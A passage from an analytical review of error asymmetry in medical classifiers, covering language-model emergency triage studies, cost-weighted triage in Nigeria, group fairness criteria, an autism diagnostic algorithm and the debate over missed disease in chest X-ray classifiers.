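In the cases with one clearly correct answer, 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%) were not urgent enough, all advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient could safely stay at home, 83 of 128 responses (65%) were too urgent, though none sent the patient to the emergency department. Errors at either end of the scale can go only one way, so these percentages don't show an overall lean towards too much or too little urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service favoured the middle options. If so, it was not cautious enough with the patients whom waiting could harm most, even though it was cautious with those who faced little risk from waiting.

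The 52% comes from 64 responses to only four descriptions of two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service never underestimated the urgency. Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continuously updates the model.

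The answer format also affects the measured error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergencies to six other models. With the original format, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the figure was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. Many of the free answers told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test or a worsening symptom called for it. The scoring counted this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once.

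A model can miss emergencies because it doesn't recognise them or because its threshold for referral is too high. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes using the same cases. They asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, and several newer models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked patients well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.95 to 0.99. When the prompt described a missed emergency as five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, GPT-5-mini referred roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the reported failure came from an implicit preference against referral.

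That conclusion goes a little too far, because lowering a threshold should increase false alarms as well as reduce missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.2. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.3, and a model that good would catch about 85% of emergencies at the same false-alarm rate. So a high threshold can't fully explain the missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the service may not have applied any single trade-off consistently. They could not test the service because that version is no longer available.

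Newer models make fewer of these errors, but the trade-off remains. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies were more likely to overstate the urgency of other cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 7 of 150 answers and overestimated it in 8. McNemar's test would show no significant imbalance between the two. But if underestimating urgency is much worse than overestimating it, the even split is a reason to ask whether the model should be more cautious.

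### Telling a model which error is worse

The obvious remedy for an unsuitable threshold is to state the ratio of harms in the prompt. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested this on the four open-weight models that had tended to answer "high" when assessing women's risk of diabetes. Each prompt gave one of 11 ratios, ranging from a missed case being 20 times as harmful as a false alarm to the reverse, and the researchers tried three wordings.

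A model had to meet two requirements. First, its answers had to move toward "high" as the harm of a missed case rose from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, and toward "low" as the harm of a false alarm rose in the same way. Second, its preference had to shift steadily across the five ratios on each side.

Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording met both requirements. These were the two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, with the original wording, which began "The cost of a false negative". Llama-3.1-8B moved toward "high" whichever error became more serious, as if it were responding to the number's size rather than its meaning. With the wording "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen-2.5-32B moved toward "low" for all but 2 of the 768 women when X rose from 2 to 20, so a clinic that used this sentence to catch more cases would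 have caught fewer.

The models had the information but rarely combined it correctly. Liu and colleagues could use the models' internal activations to recover both the patient's risk and which error the prompt described as worse, although recovering the second is partly trivial because the prompts used different words. Neither requirement tests whether the threshold moved by the right amount. The models were also small or ageing, and had to answer in one word without reasoning first.

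Newer models are better at adjusting their decisions when told how harmful each type of error is. Yamin and colleagues gave six models, each at three reasoning levels, seven ratios between the harms of the two errors, from 1:100 to 100:1. They then worked out which ratio best explained each model's decisions, given its own probability estimates. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they could reason, but barely changed their decisions when they couldn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the stated ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the ratio produced similar results.

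A model that follows the instruction may still apply the wrong threshold to its patients. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a threshold set at a stated risk of 9% would not correspond to a true risk of 9%. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians choose a ratio, review a modest number of local cases, and find the threshold that minimises the weighted errors in those cases. This works as long as the model ranks patients well and the relation between its estimates and actual outcomes stays the same.

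### Cost-weighted triage in Nigeria

With three or more possible decisions, one ratio is not enough, because each kind of mistake needs its own cost. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three language models on 200 synthetic cases of fever, based on patient records from 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. The models had to decide whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them the same day or refer them immediately. The costs for what Gabriel and Olawuyi call the "balanced" scenario were:

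| Correct decision | Treat here | Refer today | Refer now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

None of the three models assigned an emergency patient to stay at the health centre, so all scored 100% on an earlier version's safety measure. But Llama 3.1 8B gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a same-day referral instead of an immediate one, with an 8-point penalty for each error.

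The published error counts are detailed enough to use this table to calculate the average cost per patient. The last column gives ranges because the counts don't show which kind of referral some patients wrongly received.

| Model | Accuracy | Too little urgency | Too much urgency | Average cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 4 | 70 | 0.71–0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 21 | 43 | 0.91–1.00 |
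| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 106 | 2 | 3.82–3.84 |

Claude has the lowest cost despite being less accurate than Llama 3.3 70B, because nearly all its errors were of the lower-cost kind. However, Gabriel and Olawuyi report costs of 1.91 for Claude and 1.86 for Llama 3.3 70B, which ranks Llama first. The printed costs and error counts can't produce those figures, so the published ranking for this scenario is unreliable.

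Their main conclusion is that the best model depends on how much harm each kind of error does. They report a different winner in each of three scenarios. When missed emergencies were catastrophic and unnecessary referrals did little harm, a rule of referring everyone immediately outperformed all three models, partly because half the test cases were emergencies. When hospital capacity was scarce, Llama 3.1 8B performed best.

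The error counts support that conclusion even without the reported weights. Claude made 27 more unnecessary escalations than Llama 3.3 70B and missed 17 fewer same-day referrals. If all unnecessary escalations are equally harmful, Llama becomes the better choice once each does more than 17/27, or about 63%, of the harm of a missed referral. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a triage platform in Nigeria, describe their weights as illustrative and say that a health system would need to set its own.

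### Disagreement about harms

The usual objection to these calculations is that people disagree about how bad each error is. The clinicians who considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for ADNEX were implicitly treating a missed malignancy as between 19 times (at 5%) and 1.5 times (at 40%) as bad as an unnecessary operation. Yamin and colleagues argue that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public payer may all reasonably want different trade-offs. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* notes that the harms may be medical, monetary or psychosocial. A payer may care most about the price of an unnecessary scan and a patient about a week of fear, but using the formula means putting both on one scale.

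One reply is that any classification threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a false negative, so some ratio is unavoidable. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, the ratios that models applied by default varied widely between models, and even between reasoning levels of the same model. This is a good argument for choosing the ratio openly, but it doesn't establish who should choose it.

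Disagreement about the ratio of harms also sometimes makes no difference. If one of two classifiers has the higher net benefit at every ratio that somebody seriously defends, nobody needs to agree on the exact ratio. This is nearly true of Qwen and Claude, since Qwen is probably not the best option at any ratio. But the best choice often depends on the ratio. If 28% of the Thessaloniki patients needed admission, admitting everybody would do less harm than following Claude once a missed admission was about eight times as bad as an unnecessary one.

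The formula wrongly treats the harm of each false alarm as fixed, even though no hospital can admit everybody. An unnecessary admission does little harm in a half-empty ward but a great deal in a full one, where it takes a bed from someone else. Patients, clinicians and payers therefore disagree partly about whose harm to count, as well as how much weight to give it.

A third reply is to report the probability and let the people affected choose the threshold. This suits a decision such as ovarian surgery, where the patient bears most of the harm of either error. It suits emergency triage less well, because a patient who chooses a very low threshold lengthens the queue for everyone. In triage, a hospital has to set one threshold for all its patients. Methods for estimating that threshold often start by asking clinicians, as *Piloting a new method* does, so the result reflects the clinicians'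 view of the harms, which patients may not share.

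## Comparing false positives and false negatives across patient groups

Even when a hospital applies the same threshold to everyone, errors may be more common in some patient groups than in others. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 criteria in the literature for judging such differences, only 19 of them designed for health care. Readers need to know only five criteria to follow the main disputes.

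### Five criteria

To check these criteria, an evaluator calculates one or two figures for each patient group and compares them between groups. TP, FN, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in a group.

| Criterion | Must be the same in every group | Clinical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | TP/(TP + FN) | Patients with the disease have the same chance of a correct diagnosis. |
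| Equalized odds | TP/(TP + FN) and FP/(FP + TN) | In addition, patients without the disease have the same chance of a false alarm. |
| Predictive parity | TP/(TP + FP) | A positive result is equally trustworthy. |
| Calibration within groups | P(disease, given score s) = s, for every s | A 20% risk means 20% for everybody. |
| Treatment equality | FP/FN | There are equally many false alarms for each missed case. |

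The first two criteria come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper defined equal opportunity for an outcome that people want, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. In medicine, that outcome is usually detection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* applies equal opportunity to UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in children. Under this criterion, an infected child should have the same chance of a high-risk result whatever the child's race.

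### Treatment equality

Treatment equality is the criterion closest to error asymmetry between diagnoses, because it uses the same two numbers as McNemar's test, the counts of false positives and false negatives. McNemar's test compares these counts within one table, while treatment equality compares their ratio between tables. A classifier with nine false positives for each false negative satisfies treatment equality if that ratio is the same in every group. The earlier classifier for breathless men and women passes McNemar's test but violates treatment equality, because its ratio is 4 among the men and 0.25 among the women.

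A classifier can have the same error rates in two patient groups but a different ratio of false positives to false negatives in each. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients, and the disease is three times as common in the second group. The second group will then have fewer false positives for each false negative.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
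|---|---:|---:|
| True positives | 90 | 270 |
| False negatives | 10 | 30 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 |
| True negatives | 810 | 630 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 79% |
| False positives per false negative | 9 | 2.3 |

Equalized odds holds, but treatment equality and predictive parity do not. If π is the prevalence, the ratio is

FP/FN = (1 − π)/π × (false positive rate)/(false negative rate).

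Equal error rates make the second factor the same in both groups, so the ratio can be equal only if prevalence is too.

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), who defined treatment equality, give a similar example about parole. An algorithm misclassifies 40% of failures and 40% of successes, for women and men alike. Half the women fail on parole, and the algorithm makes 200 errors of each type. Among the men there are twice as many failures and the same number of successes, so it makes 400 false negatives and 200 false positives. Berk and colleagues call this 2:1 ratio a "cost ratio" and take it to mean that, for men, a false positive is treated as twice as bad as a false negative. That reading is doubtful, because the men's example differs from the women's only in the number of failures.

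*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that treatment equality also disregards everyone the classifier diagnosed correctly. If a classifier makes 9 false positives and 1 false negative per 1,000 men, and 90 false positives and 10 false negatives per 1,000 women, it satisfies the criterion even though women suffer ten times as many errors. The ratio is also undefined when its denominator is zero. Matos and colleagues rate treatment equality "inadvisable" for clinical models because its implications are unclear. They give equalized odds the same rating because there is no agreed way to combine its two rates into one figure, but they are more willing to accept the two rates reported side by side.

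### Why predictive parity and equalized odds conflict

Predictive parity failed in the example above, and it had to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that links the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and prevalence. In a group of n patients, nπ have the disease, and the classifier detects

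TP = nπ(1 − FNR)

of them. Because PPV = TP/(TP + FP), the number of false positives is

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing this by the n(1 − π) patients without the disease gives

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in prevalence produces a difference in the false positive rate. The table shows this per 1,000 patients for a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 20%.

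| Prevalence | True positives | False negatives | False positives | False positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 240 | 60 | 103 | 14.7% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 34 | 3.8% |

People without the disease are almost four times as likely to get a false alarm if they are in the first group. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 3.8% while keeping its PPV at 70% would mean missing 79% of its cases instead of 20%.

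Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be classed as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings could be true, because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. With equal PPVs and FNRs, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

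Treatment equality does hold in the table above, with 1.7 false positives per false negative in each group. Equal sensitivity gives the groups the same ratio of false negatives to true positives, and equal PPV gives them the same ratio of false positives to true positives, so their ratios of false positives to false negatives must also match. The degree of over-prediction, which is sensitivity divided by PPV, is the same too, and in each group the classifier predicts 14% more cases of the disease than there are.

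*Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines which fairness criteria are compatible when prevalence differs between groups. It considers seven criteria based on the confusion matrix and counts a combination as possible only if it leaves the classifier some freedom, which excludes solutions such as never predicting the disease. Any two of the seven can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three are possible, and no set of four is. One of the five combines equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality. Equalized odds cannot be combined with treatment equality, so an evaluator who wants the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group has to accept unequal sensitivities, unequal false positive rates, or both.

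### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

Chouldechova's identity applies to labels at a particular threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict in the scores themselves, so it exists before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
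- Patients with the disease have the same average score in each group.
- Patients without the disease have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the scores predict the disease perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of patients with the disease and x the average score of those without it. Calibrated scores add up to the number of cases, so in each group

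π = πy + (1 − π)x, or π/(1 − π) = x/(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the prevalence π must be too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, either the prevalences are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. These results apply equally to doctors' risk estimates.

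A very good classifier can still have unequal error rates. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, used causal diagrams to work out which criteria the best possible predictor would satisfy. In one case, a disease looks the same in two groups but is more common in one. A score that ignores group membership then satisfies equalized odds but is not calibrated within each group. Taking membership into account can make the score calibrated in both groups, but it then violates equalized odds.

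The next table gives an example of the second kind of score. It assumes the same prevalences as before and the same bell curves as the earlier threshold tables, with a d′ of 2.56. A missed case is again ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is a 9% risk in both groups. Each group has 10,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 91% | 97% |
| Specificity | 89% | 76% |
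| Positive predictive value | 48% | 64% |
| False negatives | 93 | 97 |
| False positives | 967 | 1,664 |
| False positives per false negative | 10 | 17 |

Patients with the same risk always get the same label here, regardless of group, yet the classifier violates every criterion in the first table except calibration within groups. *Machine learning fairness notions* suggests that treatment equality suits situations where a false positive is always a fixed number of times as bad as a false negative. This example satisfies that condition, but the ratios still differ. In the earlier example, the group with the lower prevalence had more false positives per missed case, while here it has fewer. An unequal ratio alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier gives one group's errors less weight. These calculations can't settle whether giving the same label for the same risk is enough for fairness,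 which is a moral question.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a further problem with false positive rates, which is that they depend on who is in the group as well as on how the classifier treats each person. In the first example, 70 of the 700 disease-free patients in the second group got a false alarm. If the hospital also tested 700 obviously healthy people from that group and they all tested negative, the false positive rate would fall from 10% to 5% without any change for the original patients. Treatment equality has an advantage here, because the ratio of false positives to false negatives would stay the same.

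Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing error rates both directly and after adjusting for differences between the groups' patients. If the gap disappears after adjustment, the mix of patients explains it. This only works if the data represent the patients the classifier will serve and the recorded diagnoses are reliable.

### An autism algorithm for toddlers

*Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* (Kaat, Campagna and colleagues, August 2026) covers 639 toddlers in Illinois, with an average age of 30 months, who were already receiving state services, most often for delays in speech or general development. A team of experts diagnosed autism in 80% of them after reviewing video assessments and questionnaires.

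The algorithm is a regression that uses much of the same material, including questionnaires filled in by caregivers and therapists, six items from a video-call observation of the child (the TELE-ASD-PEDS, or TAP), and four scores from a caregiver interview (the Toddler Autism Symptom Interview, or TASI). Kaat and colleagues built it on 426 of the children and tested it on the other 213. It estimates each child's probability of autism and labels the child "likely autistic" above 75%, "likely non-autistic" below 50%, and "needs further evaluation" in between. For the fairness analysis, the researchers counted only "likely autistic" as a positive result. They reported a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 84% in the test set.

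They then compared groups by five criteria. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, except for treatment equality, where it gives the difference in FP/FN. The figure for equalized odds is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and specificity. Negative predictive value is the share of negative labels that are correct.

| Groups compared | Accuracy | Equalized odds | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Treatment equality |
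|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boys and girls | 7.6 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 0.44 |
| Black and White | 3.4 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 0.33 |
| Other racial groups and White | 14.3 | 17.7 | 4.6 | 18.0 | 0.33 |
| Hispanic and non-Hispanic | 8.9 | 11.3 | 4.5 | 15.4 | 0.00 |
| With and without cognitive delay | 17.6 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 0.50 |

Kaat and colleagues wanted differences between groups to be below 10 percentage points for accuracy and equalized odds, and concluded that equalized odds failed in every comparison. For the predictive values, they planned to divide the lower value by the higher and look for a ratio of at least 80%, but they published differences instead. This affects one of their conclusions, that positive predictive value differed too much by cognitive level. The ratio is 85%, which meets their standard.

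They did not publish the underlying counts. However, the counts below reproduce all the figures for sex and cognition.

| | Autistic, detected | Autistic, missed | Not autistic, false positive | Not autistic, correctly labelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boys | 105 | 16 | 7 | 21 |
| Girls | 46 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| With cognitive delay | 110 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Without cognitive delay | 41 | 14 | 7 | 28 |
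| All children | 151 | 21 | 7 | 34 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 83%, slightly below the reported values. They also show that autism was under-predicted overall, with 21 missed cases and 7 false positives (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.01).

False negatives outnumbered false positives partly because autism was so common in this sample. The algorithm misclassified 17% of the children without autism and 12% of those with it, so at the same error rates it would over-predict autism wherever fewer than about 58% of the children had it. The balance also depends on the threshold. With a cut-off of 50%, the reported sensitivity was 98% and the specificity 78%, which means three or four missed cases and nine false positives. Most of the 21 "missed" children were therefore in the middle band, and a clinic using the algorithm as designed would have evaluated them further.

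Kaat and colleagues found that false positives were more common in what they call advantaged groups, such as boys, White children and children without cognitive delay. Missed cases were also more common in two of these groups. The algorithm missed 13% of the autistic boys and 10% of the autistic girls, a difference that could easily be chance. It missed 25% of the autistic children without cognitive delay and 6% of those with it, a difference unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.0003). Under-diagnosis means missed cases, so the figures for sex and cognition don't support Kaat and colleagues' view that the pattern of false positives is a possible sign of under-diagnosis in the other groups. The algorithm could still under-diagnose autism in children who aren't White, because the published figures aren't enough to reconstruct the counts by race.

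The paper also reports more false negatives among children with cognitive delay, although there were 7 in that group and 14 among children without a delay. It is probably referring to negative predictive value. Of the 13 children with a delay whom the algorithm labelled negative, 7 were autistic, compared with 14 of the 42 labelled negative without a delay. But 95% of the children with a delay were autistic, so even a classifier that missed very few of them would often be wrong when it gave a negative label. A clinician has more reason to doubt a negative label if the child has a delay, but the algorithm is more likely to miss an autistic child who has no delay. These two comparisons suggest opposite answers about which group the algorithm serves worse.

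The evidence from false positives is much weaker, because only 41 children in the test set were not autistic, including 13 girls and 6 children with a cognitive delay. If the seven false positives had fallen at random among the 41, there would have been about a 5% chance that all seven were boys and about a 30% chance that none had a delay. None of the girls were false positives, but the 95% confidence interval for their false positive rate still reaches 25%, which was the rate among boys. A single false positive in a girl would have reduced the equalized odds gap from 25 percentage points to 17. Matos and colleagues complain that fairness studies rarely report confidence intervals, and reporting them in this study would have considerably changed how its results are interpreted.

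Kaat and colleagues also tested the TAP and the TASI separately, using each instrument's usual cut-off. Both tended to over-diagnose autism, whereas the algorithm tended to miss it. In some groups the instruments missed no autistic children, so the ratio of false positives to false negatives (FP/FN) was undefined, and 4 of the 12 comparisons of treatment equality are blank. The criterion therefore gave no result in the groups where the errors were most one-sided. The choice of denominator also affects which comparisons are blank. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) uses FN/FP instead. With that ratio, the algorithm's results for sex and cognition would be undefined, because it made no false positives in girls or in children with a delay.

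The figures for sex don't support Kaat and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm introduced no new biases and only carried forward those of the two instruments. The gap in equalized odds was 25 points for the algorithm, compared with 16 for the TAP and 2 for the TASI, and the gaps in accuracy and both predictive values were also larger than with either instrument. Only treatment equality looked better, at 0.44 against 2.3 and 3.8. That improvement means little, because treatment equality uses the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which is small when false positives are the rarer error and can be very large when they are more common. There were so few non-autistic girls, though, that the larger gaps are not good evidence that the algorithm made the inequality worse.

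## The dispute over missed disease in chest X-ray classifiers

The autism study had too few children to show whether the gaps between groups were real. Public collections of chest X-rays contain hundreds of thousands of images, so chance is a smaller problem. Several studies have found that classifiers trained on these collections miss disease more often in some groups, including women, young people and Black patients. Researchers disagree about whether the classifiers learned from doctors who overlooked disease in those groups, or whether the gaps come from applying one threshold to groups with different rates of disease.

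### The first findings

In *CheXclusion* (2020), Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues trained neural networks on three public datasets totalling 707,626 images: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and a dataset from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Programs produced the reference diagnoses by recording which findings the radiologists' written reports mention.

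In the Boston data, the network's sensitivity was lower for women than for men on 10 of 13 disease labels. Its sensitivity for Hispanic patients was below the median of the racial groups on 9 labels, and for patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, it was below the median of the insurance groups on 10. The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest sensitivity averaged 23 percentage points across the labels.

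Low sensitivity in a group can mean that the threshold is too high for that group or that the classifier recognizes disease poorly in it. Telling these apart also requires the group's false-alarm rate.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured both kinds of error on the same three datasets. They used a single label, "no finding", which an image received if none of its disease labels was positive. (By this rule, an image whose only disease label was "uncertain" counted as "no finding".) Here the positive result is health, so the usual meaning of the errors is reversed:

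| Record | Network predicts "no finding" | Network predicts disease |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | True positive | False negative: a healthy patient labelled ill |
| Disease | False positive: a missed disease | True negative |

The false positive rate for "no finding" is the share of ill patients whom the network labels healthy. In the Boston data it was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

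The other two datasets recorded only sex and age at the time. The Stanford data showed a similar pattern, with disease missed most often in women and people aged 20 to 40. In the NIH data, the network missed disease more often in men and in people over 80. This result is hard to interpret because the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, and the test set had just 37 "no finding" images from people over 80.

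The classifiers generally labelled fewer healthy patients ill in the groups where they missed more disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both error rates, so the classifiers must be selectively labelling patients in these groups healthy. They expected the cause to be in the data, since doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups.

### One threshold for everybody

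Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in a letter to the journal, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, that this pattern has other explanations. If a network labels one group "no finding" more readily, it will recognise more of the group's healthy patients and also miss more of its ill ones. The true and false positive rates for that label then rise together, as they do when its threshold is lowered. The 2021 result rules out random noise as the cause, but not a threshold that suits some groups better than others. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had applied one threshold to everybody, chosen to maximise the overall F1 score.

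Bernhardt and colleagues named three differences between groups that could affect the results. Under population shift, the groups differ in their mix of patients, for example in age. Under prevalence shift, disease is more common in some groups than in others. Under annotation shift, similar images get different labels in different groups, for example because doctors overlook disease more often in one of them.

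Their prevalence figures come from Stanford. Among women over 40, 7% of White patients, 9% of Asian patients and 9% of Black patients had "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%.

The next table shows how much such a difference can matter. It uses the two figures for Black women and assumes calibrated scores, equal-width bell curves and a d′ of 1.7, which corresponds to the area under the ROC curve that *CheXclusion* reported for "no finding" at Stanford. The network predicts "no finding" whenever it gives that label a probability above 25%.

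| | Over 40 | Under 40 |
|---|---:|---:|
| "No finding" in the records | 9% | 21% |
| Healthy patients labelled "no finding" | 55% | 76% |
| Ill patients labelled "no finding" | 6% | 16% |
| "No finding" labels that are wrong | 52% | 45% |

As in the earlier example of two groups with different prevalences, patients with the same risk get the same label, but the network misses disease nearly three times as often in the younger women. The last row also matches the 2021 study, where a "no finding" label was correct more often for young people and women than for older people and men.

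As in the causal analysis by Pfohl and colleagues, prevalence alone has this effect only if the scores take group membership into account. The network can use group membership even when it isn't given as an input, because it can often infer age, sex and even race from an X-ray.

This explanation works better for age than for race. The racial gaps in the 2021 study came from Boston, while the letter's prevalence figures came from Stanford, where the older women differed by only two percentage points. For age, *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) also provides figures from Boston, where "no finding" is 17 percentage points less common among patients aged 60 or over than among younger ones.

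A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), argued that researchers must account for other differences between patients before they attribute a gap to group membership. One such difference may be the type of disease. In the 2021 study, the patients whom the network missed were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. A group with more lesions would have more missed disease even if the network detected lesions equally well in every group.

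### Errors copied from the records

Annotation shift is the explanation closest to the original charge of underdiagnosis, and the hardest to test. Suppose a group contains 800 ill patients and 200 healthy ones, and doctors overlooked the disease in 80 of the ill. The records then list 280 people as healthy. A network that copied the records perfectly would miss those 80 patients but show no errors when evaluated against the records. If a network instead recognised every ill patient, the same evaluation would count those 80 as false positives, or 29% of the patients recorded as healthy.

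Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training records was also in the test records. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that such a test can make an unfair network look fair, or the reverse.

Annotation shift can also produce the gaps that the 2021 study reported. In the example, overlooked disease raises the recorded share of healthy people from 20% to 28%. A network that recognises the group will favour "no finding" for ambiguous images, and will miss some ill patients whom the doctors had diagnosed correctly. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned of this kind of amplification. When the network is evaluated against the same records, this effect looks the same as that of a real difference in prevalence.

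The original authors answered both letters in 2022. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that they agreed with several points, particularly about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data, and the program that had produced the "no finding" labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address these before hospitals use the classifiers.

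That left the two sides with less to disagree about than it might seem, since Bernhardt and colleagues had not claimed that the networks were fair. They wanted to know what caused the gap in missed disease because the cause determines the remedy. A different threshold can correct for prevalence, but disease overlooked in labelling requires new labels. The 2021 paper had also argued that equal rates of missed disease are desirable even if prevalence explains the gap, because a missed diagnosis delays the patient's treatment either way.

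### Checks of the labels

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues checked how reliable the automatic labels were. Two of the team had also worked on the 2021 study. A radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the program had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity, and confirmed only 64.1% of the labels. Accuracy didn't differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or the combination of the two, but it did differ by age. It was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

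These errors are unlikely to explain why networks miss more disease in the young, whose labels were the most accurate. The check also can't detect underdiagnosis by the hospital's radiologists, because the reviewer saw only the report. If the original radiologist had overlooked a tumour, the reviewer would have confirmed "no finding".

Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks on the Boston images. At a fixed threshold, the standard network missed disease more often in Black patients than in White patients, but it also correctly identified more of the healthy Black patients. The areas under the ROC curve and the calibration errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. A single threshold would produce this pattern, although calibration against biased records can't rule out annotation shift.

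To avoid relying on the records, they compared the network's scores with patients' deaths and lengths of stay in hospital. If doctors had overlooked more disease in one group, patients in that group should die more often or stay longer than other patients with the same predicted probability of "no finding". Among the ethnic groups, only patients recorded as "Other" had more deaths and longer stays than their scores implied. This is weak evidence against severe underdiagnosis of Black patients in these data, because both outcomes depend on much that a chest X-ray doesn't show.

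In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists each judge 120 images from Boston and 120 from Stanford, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 75% to 85% of the "no finding" labels. That is higher than 64.1%, but with 20 such images per dataset, the difference could be due to chance.

The disease labels were much worse. The radiologists agreed with only 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels and 20% to 40% of the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) labels, and they often saw no abnormality. In the Stanford data, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 images. The written report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases, so the program had usually misread the report.

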